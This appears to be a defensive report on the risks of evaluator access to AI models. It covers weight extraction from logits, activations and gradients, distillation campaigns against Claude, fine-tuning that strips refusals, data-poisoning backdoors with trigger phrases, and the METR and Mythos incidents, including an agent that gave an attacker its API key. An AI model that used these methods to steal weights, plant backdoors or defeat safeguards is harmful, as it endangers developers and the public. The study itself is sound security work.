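AL2 access can be much safer if the interface only scores texts that the evaluator supplies. The evaluator can still measure how likely a dangerous answer is, but an attacker would get only one value per token. To find that a model has a width of 10,000, the attacker would need to score more than 10,000 different next tokens after each of more than 10,000 prompts. That would take over 100 million requests, which the developer would almost certainly notice.

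Other defences limit what honest evaluators can do. A developer can add noise to the logits, and the 2026 watermarking paper proposes a related method that perturbs them to hide the model's width. But an evaluator measuring a 1-in-10,000 risk needs accurate probabilities. Carlini and colleagues also suggest adding false dimensions to the last layer, which made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide instead of 768. This has little effect on the model's answers, so it may suit evaluators better.

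Leaking the last layer, W, exposes only a small part of the model. In the largest of the first LLaMA models, which has 65 billion parameters, W would have 32,000 × 8,192 entries, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the model. W can't produce an answer without the remaining layers, which turn text into the hidden vector. The width gives a rival a clue to the model's total size but doesn't reveal the number of layers, the training recipe or the data. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer.

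According to *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026), no one has extended the attack to the layer below. An attacker can solve for the last layer directly because it is a single multiplication, but the layers beneath it include nonlinear steps. The paper concludes that the obstacle is the limited information the outputs reveal about deeper layers, rather than a technique researchers have yet to find. It also describes a refinement from the original work that uses the fact that many models scale their final hidden vectors to lie on a sphere. This lets an attacker narrow the unknown mixing of W's columns to a rotation or reflection, but the attacker still learns about only one layer.

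*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on hosted models, points out that the same patterns can show when a developer has changed a model. A rival could use them to follow the developer's updates, and an evaluator could use them to check whether the model customers received in April is the one it tested in March. A developer that hides every trace of the last layer also prevents evaluators from using the patterns for this check.

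### What activations could reveal

Linear layers throughout a model multiply a list of activations x by a matrix M to produce an output y = M × x. If an outside party can record both x and y, M is the only unknown.

Suppose the layer has 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, so M contains 100 million weights. One recorded pair gives 10,000 equations, one for each output. With 10,000 independent pairs there are 100 million equations, as many as there are unknowns. If the recorded inputs are the columns of a matrix X and the outputs are the columns of Y, then

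M = Y × X<sup>−1</sup>.

This gives M itself, with no unknown mixing. The layer produces a new pair for every token, so 7,500 words of text could again be enough. At 2 bytes a number, the recordings take up 10,000 × 20,000 × 2 bytes, or 400 MB. The thief has to take out twice as much data as by copying the 200 MB of weights in M, but the recordings look like data collected for honest research.

This is a calculation, not a report of an actual attack on a leading model. In practice, an attacker would need more than 10,000 pairs, because some would probably be near-duplicates and rounding would make the solution less precise. Some models send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, so the attacker would have to collect enough tokens for each sub-network.

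A developer can make the attack much harder by returning only the activations between larger blocks of the model. An attacker who sees the values immediately before and after each multiplication can solve for one matrix at a time. But each block contains several matrices with nonlinear steps between them, so the simple formula doesn't work on a whole block. Many studies of a model's internal state need only the values between blocks, so this restriction may not hinder evaluators much.

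The arithmetic also shows that a research API (an interface that runs an outside party's analyses on the developer's servers) should limit the bytes that leave the servers. This works better than limiting the number of prompts, which would do little because one long document can supply all the pairs. A byte limit also works better against the copying of weights. For a model with a trillion parameters made up entirely of square layers like this one, the recordings would total about 4 TB, twice the size of the weights. The recordings for a single layer would fit easily within a limit of 1 GB a day, although that layer would contain only 0.01% of the weights.

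The limit has to cover all results, not just files labelled as activations. A dishonest analyst whose code runs on the server could solve for M there, round each weight to 4 bits and download the 50 MB result. The developer therefore also needs to control which analyses the API will run.

An honest evaluator's results can be much smaller than the raw activations. An evaluator looking for signs of deception might reduce the 10,000 activations at each token to one score. At 2 bytes a score, the results for 10 million tokens come to 20 MB. A thief who filled all 20 MB with weights could take only a tenth of one layer at full precision. A developer can therefore allow a large study of activations under a tight limit on exported data, as long as the evaluator doesn't need to export the raw values.

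The nearest published evidence comes from embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes work from 2023 in which researchers copied such models using only the lists that an interface returned. Researchers have also reconstructed text from the output of an OpenAI embedding model, using a method called Vec2Text. The method starts with a guess at the original text, turns the guess into numbers with the same model, and keeps correcting it until its numbers are close to those of the original.

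Embedding models are usually much smaller than leading language models, and copying one means imitating what it does, not recovering its exact weights. Reconstructing text is a more immediate concern. If an evaluator stores activations from a test on real customer conversations, someone who steals the files may be able to read parts of those conversations. The evaluator should protect these files as carefully as the transcripts.

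### Whether older attacks with gradients still work

Milli and colleagues (2019), as Carlini and colleagues summarise their work, showed that an attacker who can compute a small network's gradients can steal a nearly exact copy of it. The network had two layers and used ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Take a network with two inputs and two such units:

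f = 3 × max(0, x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>) + 2 × max(0, x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>)

When both units are on, the gradient with respect to the inputs is (5, −1). When x<sub>2</sub> rises above x<sub>1</sub>, the first unit switches off and the gradient becomes (2, 2). The difference is (3, −3), which is 3 times the first unit's weights (1, −1). An attacker can recover the units one by one by moving the input across their boundaries.

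Later researchers estimated the gradients from outputs alone and extended the method to deeper ReLU networks, but Carlini and colleagues give several reasons why this work doesn't scale to commercial language models. These models:

- take tokens as inputs, so an attacker can't nudge an input by a tiny amount
- often use other kinds of unit, which don't switch off at a sharp boundary
- contain attention and normalisation steps that the attacks can't handle
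- are orders of magnitude larger
- return their outputs with limited precision

Customers face those obstacles, but an evaluator with AL3 access receives real gradients and may be able to change activations by tiny amounts, which removes the first obstacle and perhaps the last. The units, the extra steps and the size of the model are still obstacles to the original method.

However, gradients also allow simpler attacks on single layers. The gradient of a token's logit with respect to the final hidden vector is that token's row of W. In the five-token example, the gradient for token C is (1, 1). An evaluator who requests this gradient for every token gets W without the unknown mixing. Deeper in the model, the gradient at a linear layer's input equals the gradient at its output multiplied by M with its rows and columns swapped. Someone who records both gradients can solve for M just as they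 could with activations, so the same limits should cover gradients and activations.

A second group of older attacks requires the attacker to already have most of the model. Carlini and colleagues describe work by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2021) on a model with a public encoder (the part that turns text into hidden vectors) and a private last layer. Attackers can run the encoder themselves to get the hidden vector h for any prompt, then use h and the model's outputs to work out the last layer. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a 2021 attack of this kind on BERT, an early language model from Google. The attackers sent random inputs and adjusted a copy of the last layer until its outputs matched the model's.

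This attack doesn't work on a closed frontier model, because the attacker has no public copy of the layers below the last one. It could work on a product whose developer added a private last layer to an openly published model and left the other layers unchanged. If the developer fine-tuned those layers too, the published copy would give slightly wrong hidden vectors, making the attack less accurate.

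Access to several checkpoints can also reveal what a model was trained on. If a sentence's log-probability rises from −60 to −5 after a round of training, the new training data probably included that sentence or something very like it. An evaluator can use this to check whether test questions got into the training data, but a rival could use it to guess which datasets the developer bought. AL1 already allows queries to checkpoints, and AL2 adds the log-probabilities that make such comparisons precise.

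An attacker may be able to reverse engineer parts of a model without seeing its outputs. Wei and colleagues (2020) showed that someone with a program running on the same server as a language model could work out the sizes of all its hidden layers. A developer that lets outsiders run their own code should therefore keep that code off the machines that run other confidential models.

### How distillation works and why raw reasoning helps

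A rival that wants a model's abilities but doesn't need its exact weights can use distillation. It sends a "teacher" model a large number of prompts and trains a "student" model to predict the answers token by token. Developers do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

A student model can learn much more from a teacher model's raw reasoning text than from its answers alone. If the answer to a hard maths problem is 17, a student trained only on that answer has to find a method itself. A 2,000-token reasoning text shows how the teacher divided up the problem, found a mistake and checked the result, and the student can learn from every step. Log-probabilities also help, because they show the probability the teacher assigned to each alternative token.

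Developers therefore hide raw reasoning from customers. Claude now summarizes its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Rivals have tried to get around this. One laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign.

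Evaluators are permitted to see a model's raw reasoning at AL1, the lowest level of deep access in the scale by Charnock and colleagues, although this is the material that distillers work hardest to get. Evaluators have good reason to ask for it, because it may show that the model recognised a test or planned to deceive, which a summary could leave out.

### The distillation campaigns reported in 2026

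In February Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the three companies used resellers that spread their requests over many accounts, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

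Besides collecting answers, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. A company can use such grades as the reward signal when it trains its own model by trial and error.

In a 10 June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. The September report added more companies and much higher numbers.

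| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
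| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so their totals shouldn't be added. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Anthropic also reported that SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude and that MiniMax had set up a reseller through a shell company.

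In a February memo to the US House Select Committee on China, OpenAI also accused DeepSeek and others of using "obfuscated" distillation methods to "free-ride" on its investments, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). It had already said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have used its data without permission.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed covered them. Alibaba had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, by the time of its June article. That article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute. He called the allegations a "kick away the ladder" tactic and said that distillation was common across the industry.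 That is true, but it doesn't answer the charge that the companies used fake accounts.

Anthropic has its own interests in the dispute and used the February accusations to argue for export controls on AI chips. Critics can also point to its own record with other people's work, since it paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026).

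The US government broadly supports the accusations. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The advisory has at least one problem with its dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and R1 came out early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but they don't say so.

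Anthropic could count the traffic in its own logs, so the totals are probably the most reliable part of its account. It is harder for outsiders to check who was behind the accounts, because much of the evidence is private metadata. It is even harder to tell how much the campaigns improved the rivals' models. Some of the exchanges were not training examples. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers its answers, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Just Security cites the Brookings Institution's more cautious view that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories come close to American performance with far less computing power.

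These campaigns used ordinary customer access, so a developer can't prevent distillation by turning evaluators away. But evaluators can give a distiller raw reasoning and models that aren't on sale, which customers can't. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. An evaluator's login to a model like that would be valuable to a rival. Anthropic lists security research programmes among the routes that people already exploit most often to set up fraudulent accounts.

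An evaluator who saves 10,000 transcripts has about 0.3% of what Alibaba collected on its busiest day. The transcripts still pose a risk because they may contain full reasoning, and Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. But the developer knows who the evaluator is and roughly how many requests the tests need. If an account approved for 10,000 test runs makes 200,000, the developer can suspend it the same day and ask why, which is much easier than finding 24,000 fake customers among millions of real ones.

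## Judging the risk of tampering when outsiders can modify a model

Reverse engineering needs only permission to read what a model produces. Some evaluators also ask to change the model's weights, usually by fine-tuning it, and Hurel and colleagues rank this write access as the riskiest kind. The risk in practice depends mostly on which copy of the model the evaluator can change. An alteration to the version on sale affects every customer until someone notices, rather than just the few people who can reach a test copy.

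### Why evaluators ask to change a model

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss model in 2025, its researchers trained copies to be as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ordinary model scored 0.0 on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer. The team then rewarded a copy for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to 0%, and trained it on biology tasks with a web browser. The altered copy beat the human expert baseline on the same questions, so the original score badly understated what the model could do once modified. The copy still fell short of experts at debugging laboratory protocols.

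Fine-tuning can also bring back knowledge that a developer has tried to remove. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested eight "unlearning" methods on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The most successful method cut the model's score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 70% to 26%, roughly what guessing would give. The best attack that used only prompts raised the score to 28%, but the best attack that modified the model raised it to 66%. The team could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps (weight updates) of fine-tuning. One method held the score to 36%, but the models it produced often struggled to write fluent sentences.

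Tampering attacks can be relevant to a closed model even though its customers can't modify its weights. In experiments by Che and colleagues, models that were more vulnerable to modification also tended to be more vulnerable to prompts, and fine-tuning usually recovered more than the best prompts did. A fine-tuning test can therefore give a cautious estimate of what undiscovered jailbreaks might achieve. This is a good reason to allow fine-tuning on closed models, although the evidence comes from small open ones.

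With AL3 access, an evaluator can also choose the loss function. To test how firmly a safeguard holds, it might minimise

loss = L<sub>answer</sub> + λ × L<sub>ordinary</sub>

L<sub>answer</sub> falls as the model becomes more likely to give answers it used to refuse. L<sub>ordinary</sub> rises if the model gets worse at ordinary tasks, and λ sets the balance between the two. Without L<sub>ordinary</sub>, the training might remove the refusals but damage the model so much that its harmful answers are useless. The evaluator can count the training steps needed to remove the refusals and compare that number across safeguards.

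Evaluators can run some tests without write access. They can query a helpful-only model, as Charnock and colleagues note, or the developer can do the training itself, as OpenAI did before it tested the altered gpt-oss with SecureBio. If the developer does the training, the evaluator has to trust that it trained the copy hard enough. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for tests on a version that almost never refuses, and for fine-tuning as well if the developer will release the weights. Even then, the framework treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

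Write access is easiest to justify when customers will be able to fine-tune the model, or when the evaluator needs to know how easily a safeguard can be removed. The evaluator can't learn this from a helpful-only model, because its developer never trained it to refuse.

### Misuse, escape and changes to the public version

If an evaluator already has a helpful-only model, removing the refusals from another copy adds little risk of misuse. Training the copy to be better at hacking could add more, but it takes much more work. When assessing gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, suitable data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. A developer can therefore limit how much new skill an evaluator adds by capping the computing power for each project. The cap would do little to protect refusals, because removing them takes very little computing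 power.

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) undid the model's safety training for less than $200, using a single graphics processor. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, or 95%, and the altered one refused five. Its score on a test of general knowledge went from 62% to 63%, so the change had not made it less able.

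Newer models are still vulnerable to tampering. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five with added defences. They tried 40 settings for each attack and kept only results that lowered a model's score on a general test by no more than 10%. After the most effective attack, every model scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it answers harmful requests. They also cite a review of the defences. Inventors often report that their defences resist thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best lasted only several hundred when other researchers tested them.

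A thief who steals a model's ordinary weights can remove the refusals with little extra work. Losing an evaluator's altered copy is therefore only slightly worse than losing the original, unless the evaluator has also taught that copy dangerous new skills. The developer should protect both copies equally well and shouldn't count on safety training to limit the damage from a theft.

The method that Lermen and colleagues used, called LoRA, also makes it possible to let an evaluator change a model without giving it a complete altered copy. LoRA leaves a layer's weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes

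y = W × x + B × A × x

Suppose W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, B has 16 columns, and A has 16 rows. W contains 100 million weights, while B and A together contain 320,000, or 0.32% as many. This small addition, called an adapter, is easy to store separately and delete. It is also easy to steal, but a thief can't run it without the original weights. If the developer started from an openly published model, though, anyone can download those weights.

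A change that reaches the public version is the most serious of the three harms, and it doesn't require a malicious evaluator. Hossain and colleagues note that fine-tuning even on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. If a developer released such a copy by mistake, customers would get a less safe model. A malicious outsider would more likely try to plant a backdoor.

### How few poisoned examples a backdoor needs

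Outsiders can plant a backdoor without write access to the weights by poisoning the training data, slipping in examples that teach the model the behaviour they want. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, contradicted that assumption. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

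The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model, which was trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose by more than 200 after the trigger, and a rise of just 50 noticeably spoiled the text.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what evaluators and contractors do. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, so an attacker doesn't need a copy of the weights.

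The study doesn't prove that 250 documents could plant a useful backdoor in a leading commercial model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that makes an AI agent sabotage its work in particular situations may need more examples. The largest model tested was small by current standards. Most importantly, the team did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) would survive the safety training that normally follows. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

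Earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive later training is mixed. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) reported backdoors that persisted through safety training. According to Souly and colleagues, that work found persistence more likely in large models, but its backdoors were not introduced during pretraining. Developers can't safely assume that later training will remove a backdoor, so they have good reason to keep untrusted examples out of their data.

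### Following one request through two arrangements

Suppose an evaluator sends 500 questions and answers about biology and asks the developer to fine-tune a model on them. The developer can run this job separately from its own training work, or with the same storage and tools its staff use to prepare the next release.

| Stage | Separate copy | Shared with release work |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | The examples go to a folder that only this project can use | The examples go to a folder that other training jobs also read |
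| Training | The job reads the original weights, cannot overwrite them, and saves an adapter elsewhere | The job saves a new checkpoint beside the developer's own |
| Testing | Only the evaluator can query the altered model | The model's answers join the developer's general store of conversations |
| Afterwards | The developer deletes the adapter and the examples | An engineer may build on the checkpoint, or a later job may train on the examples or answers |
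| People affected by a bad change | Those who can reach the test copy | Every customer of the next release |

With the separate copy, a backdoor in the 500 examples would affect only the evaluator. In the shared arrangement, it could reach the public without anyone breaking a rule, because an engineer might choose the wrong file for release. OpenAI created altered versions of gpt-oss internally for testing and did not release them, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

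However, deleting the copy is not enough if data from the test goes back into training. If the evaluator finds 300 prompts that defeat the safeguards, the developer's quickest repair may be to train the next version on those prompts with better answers. The evaluator would then be writing part of the training data for a release, even though it never had permission to change the release weights. It is safer for the developer's staff to write new examples from the evaluator's description of the fault. This takes staff time, and the new examples may miss some detail that made the original prompts work.

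Data contractors can't work on a separate copy in this way, because they supply data for the model that customers will use. Souly and colleagues mention that attackers could infiltrate such contractors, although researchers have given less attention to how practical this is than to the poisoning of public web pages. A contractor with no access to the model may therefore have a better opportunity to tamper with a release than an evaluator who can fine-tune an isolated copy.

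A shared setting can cause the same problem as a shared file. If an evaluator is allowed to switch off the classifiers, and the switch affects the whole service instead of one account, customers lose that protection even though the weights haven't changed. Hurel and colleagues also warn of tampering with the serving layer, the software that runs the model for its users.

Embedded evaluators need particular care because they work with internal tools. They should be able to read release checkpoints if the assessment requires it, but they rarely need permission to overwrite them. The developer should remove any write permission when the work ends, because someone could otherwise use an old account to change later versions.

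### What each check can miss

Hurel and colleagues list sandboxed fine-tuning among their safeguards, but their table of controls has no entry for model manipulation. A developer therefore has to assemble its own checks, and no single check covers every way of tampering with a model.

**Hashes of the released weights.** A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short number, which is 256 bits long with the common SHA-256 method. Changing one weight out of a trillion changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash. The developer records the hash when it approves a release and compares it with the hash of the files on its servers. Hashing a 2 TB model takes about 17 minutes if the files are read at 2 GB a second.

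A matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since the developer recorded the hash. If poisoned data had planted a backdoor before then, the hash would still match. A hash of the main weights also doesn't detect an adapter loaded on top of them, a changed system prompt or a disabled classifier, so the developer needs to hash those files too. Compressed versions of the model need their own hashes. Someone who can alter both the weights and the recorded hash can hide the change, so a different team should keep the record.

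The developer can run the same tests before and after outsiders have had access. A clear fall in refusals would reveal careless fine-tuning, including benign fine-tuning that weakens safeguards by accident. The tests probably wouldn't reveal a backdoor. In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger, and mostly did so even when a prompt contained a similar phrase. Guessing the trigger is usually hopeless, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>15</sup> possible triggers of only three tokens.

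Reviewers can check all the data an outside party supplies for poisoned examples before it enters training, but checking only a sample works just for small datasets. If 250 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has about a 92% chance of including at least one. If 250 of a million are poisoned, even a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 22% chance.

The reviewer also has to recognise the poison. Gibberish is easy to spot, but evaluators' data is harder to judge because a test of dangerous abilities may legitimately contain thousands of harmful questions and answers. A filter for harmful text would also remove the useful data, and a reviewer who expects such text may overlook an odd phrase beside it. Developers should therefore keep evaluators' data out of training by default and review every item if they make an exception. If they label each item with its source, they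 can later find everything from one supplier, but they may have to retrain the model to remove that data's effects.

**Separate storage.** Keeping outsiders' files under separate accounts and permissions prevents most accidental mixing, and transfer records can show when someone moves a file across. These measures don't stop an administrator with access to both sides from copying the wrong checkpoint, and they don't detect poisoned files in an approved transfer. They also don't prevent misuse of the altered model within its own area. To catch that, the developer has to monitor the evaluator's requests, which is difficult when the agreed test consists of asking for dangerous things.

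## Checking the security of the outside party itself

A developer learns little from monitoring an evaluator's requests if someone else is using the evaluator's account. Anyone who steals an honest evaluator's password can do whatever the evaluator is allowed to do, and the developer's logs will show a known account running what looks like a routine test. The thief may also get into the evaluator's own computers, which the developer can't monitor.

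Evaluators are worth attacking because they can collect sensitive information from several developers. For a single report in early 2026, METR saw the raw reasoning of four competing developers' internal models. It had only about 30 staff the summer before. An attacker who couldn't break into any of the four developers might try METR instead.

The risk grows with each outside party a developer gives access to. Suppose it works with ten, and criminals have a 2% chance of breaking into each one in a given year. The chance that they break into at least one is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18%. The 2% is invented. The true figure depends on how well each party protects itself, so a developer should check a party's security before giving it access.

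### How an attacker used METR's credits for three weeks

On 31 August, METR (2026) published an account of two security incidents from earlier in the year. METR sorts its data and credentials (the keys and passwords that give access) into four categories, and these categories largely determined how much an attacker could reach.

| Category | Data | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published | Results and transcripts that are already public | None |
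| 2. Generic model access | Unpublished results and transcripts from public models | Keys to public models |
| 3. Sensitive model access | Results and transcripts from private models, or with hidden reasoning | Keys to private models, hidden reasoning or models without their usual safeguards |
| 4. Highly sensitive information | Architectures, training processes, release dates, internal incidents | None listed |

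The first incident began in March with a researcher who had no access to categories 3 and 4. The researcher was running AI agents on a personal rented server behind a Google login. The server held an API key, a long password that a program sends with each request to a model. An AI tool had written the app, and a fault in it could silently switch off the login check and let everyone in. The server stayed open to the internet for several days.

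METR suspects that the attacker searched lists of newly registered websites for names connected with AI agents. The attacker then asked one of the agents for the key, and the agent provided it. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits.

METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed sooner. Its staff were used to very heavy use and odd error messages, because large tests of unreleased models produce both. Its dashboard didn't show all users the requests that the developer had refused for exceeding a rate limit. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so no bill arrived, and METR couldn't set a spending limit on the key.

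The last of these is partly the developer's responsibility, because an outside party with a free, unlimited key doesn't get the warning that an ordinary customer gets from unexpected charges on a credit card statement.

Once METR realised that the extra use didn't belong to a test, it cut off all of the researcher's access, stopped the server, replaced every credential on it and wiped the researcher's laptop. It also told the developer. Calif, an outside security firm, confirmed METR's findings and independently searched for further damage. METR has since tightened its rules on putting its credentials on equipment it doesn't own, and researchers now need a security review before they publish an app. It has also added spending alerts to keys where it can.

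The attacker got only a key to models that anyone could pay to use. If the same server had held a key to a helpful-only model, the same fault could have given a criminal three weeks of access to that model. METR's detection worked badly in this case, and most of the protection came from the separation between categories 2 and 3.

### The exposed database in May

In early May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to leading models. They used AI agents to search for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords, scanned METR's new services and sent deceptive messages to its staff.

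During the same period, METR's own public website for viewing transcripts had a bug in its database search that could have given outsiders unpublished results. The database was supposed to hold only material from categories 1 and 2, but someone had accidentally included transcripts from category 3.

An independent researcher found the bug and reported it. METR took the search tool offline and paid the researcher a reward. The hackers had already probed the tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or read anything private. METR considers it highly unlikely that they reached the sensitive transcripts, because they would have had to find the bug, pick out the right files and download them without triggering an error message.

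METR also admits a mistake in its response. After the warning, it shut down nearly all its public services, including the faulty one. A few days later it put that service back online without having noticed the bug, but the hackers didn't return to it.

METR has since moved its public websites to an environment separate from its internal systems. It has hired a security lead, made its credentials expire sooner, and started logging database queries and watching for unusual use of keys. It also plans to hire a full-time security engineer.

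To the best of METR's knowledge, neither incident gave an attacker anything from categories 3 or 4. The evidence is better for March, because Calif independently checked that conclusion. For May, METR describes Calif's work as further attack testing, so the conclusion that nobody read the sensitive transcripts rests mainly on METR's own reading of its logs. In both cases METR published faults it could have kept quiet, and developers shouldn't punish it for that. A developer that asks every evaluator for its record of incidents and near misses will learn more from evaluators that list them in detail than from those that report none.

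### The reported use of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, to find and fix weaknesses in their software. On 21 April Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents it had seen and an unnamed person familiar with the matter.

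According to the extracts in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, that person had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through a company they had done contract work for. The group guessed where Mythos was on Anthropic's systems from the format Anthropic had used for other models. A breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, had revealed details of that format. The source also said the group could use "a slew of other unreleased Anthropic AI models".

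Anthropic told CBS News (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*) that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through the environment of one of its outside vendors. At that point it had found no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems. The statement neither confirms nor contradicts the claims about guessed locations and other unreleased models.

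The people in Bloomberg's account sent prompts to Mythos on someone else's servers, and nothing in the account suggests that they copied its weights. The word "leaked" in the headline of *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) could therefore mislead readers. Unlike Meta and Mistral after their leaks, Anthropic can end this kind of access by closing an account.

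Someone who can only send queries to a model can still do a lot of harm if the model is good at hacking. Bloomberg's source said that the group had no wish to cause damage and had avoided prompts about cybersecurity. It built simple websites instead, partly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. A monitor that looks only for dangerous requests would miss a group like this until the group made one.

David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". He argued that because Anthropic had given access to about 40 companies, thousands of people probably had it. Giving more people access does raise the risk of a leak, but Bloomberg reported that this one came through an evaluation contractor, so a shorter list of partner companies might not have prevented it.

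A tighter limit on each account might have prevented the alleged unauthorized access to Mythos. Underhill (2026), in *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, quotes Shane Fry of RunSafe Security as saying the users had reportedly got in "by just changing a model name". If he is right, the contractor's account worked for models that its owner had no reason to use. Underhill recommends hard-to-predict addresses, among other measures. These would slow down someone guessing, but they wouldn't stop someone who had seen the address in a leaked file. A server that checks every request against a list of the models allowed for that account would refuse the request even if the address was correct.

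The published extracts don't make clear whether the contract work had ended. If it had, someone forgot to close the account. If the work was still under way, the account was open for good reason but its permissions were too broad. A developer needs to guard against both mistakes, because removing former contractors' access doesn't limit what current contractors can reach.

### Data contractors and their suppliers

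The breach at Mercor shows that attackers can reach a company through the software it uses. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, criminals got into Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that another group of hackers had compromised. They allegedly took about 4 TB of data, including personal information about people who had applied for work. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor, and several groups of people sued it.

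If Bloomberg's source is right, the route to Mythos began with a flaw in a free software tool, passed through a data contractor and ended with a login from an evaluation company. This could have happened even if Anthropic had defended its own servers perfectly. When ten outside parties use the same tool, one flaw can expose all ten at once.

Business Insider reported in July 2025 that a data contractor for Anthropic had left a folder open to anyone. No attacker was involved. A weekly automatic search for files that anyone can open would probably have found the folder. Such a search is cheap, and a developer can reasonably require it of every contractor that handles training instructions.

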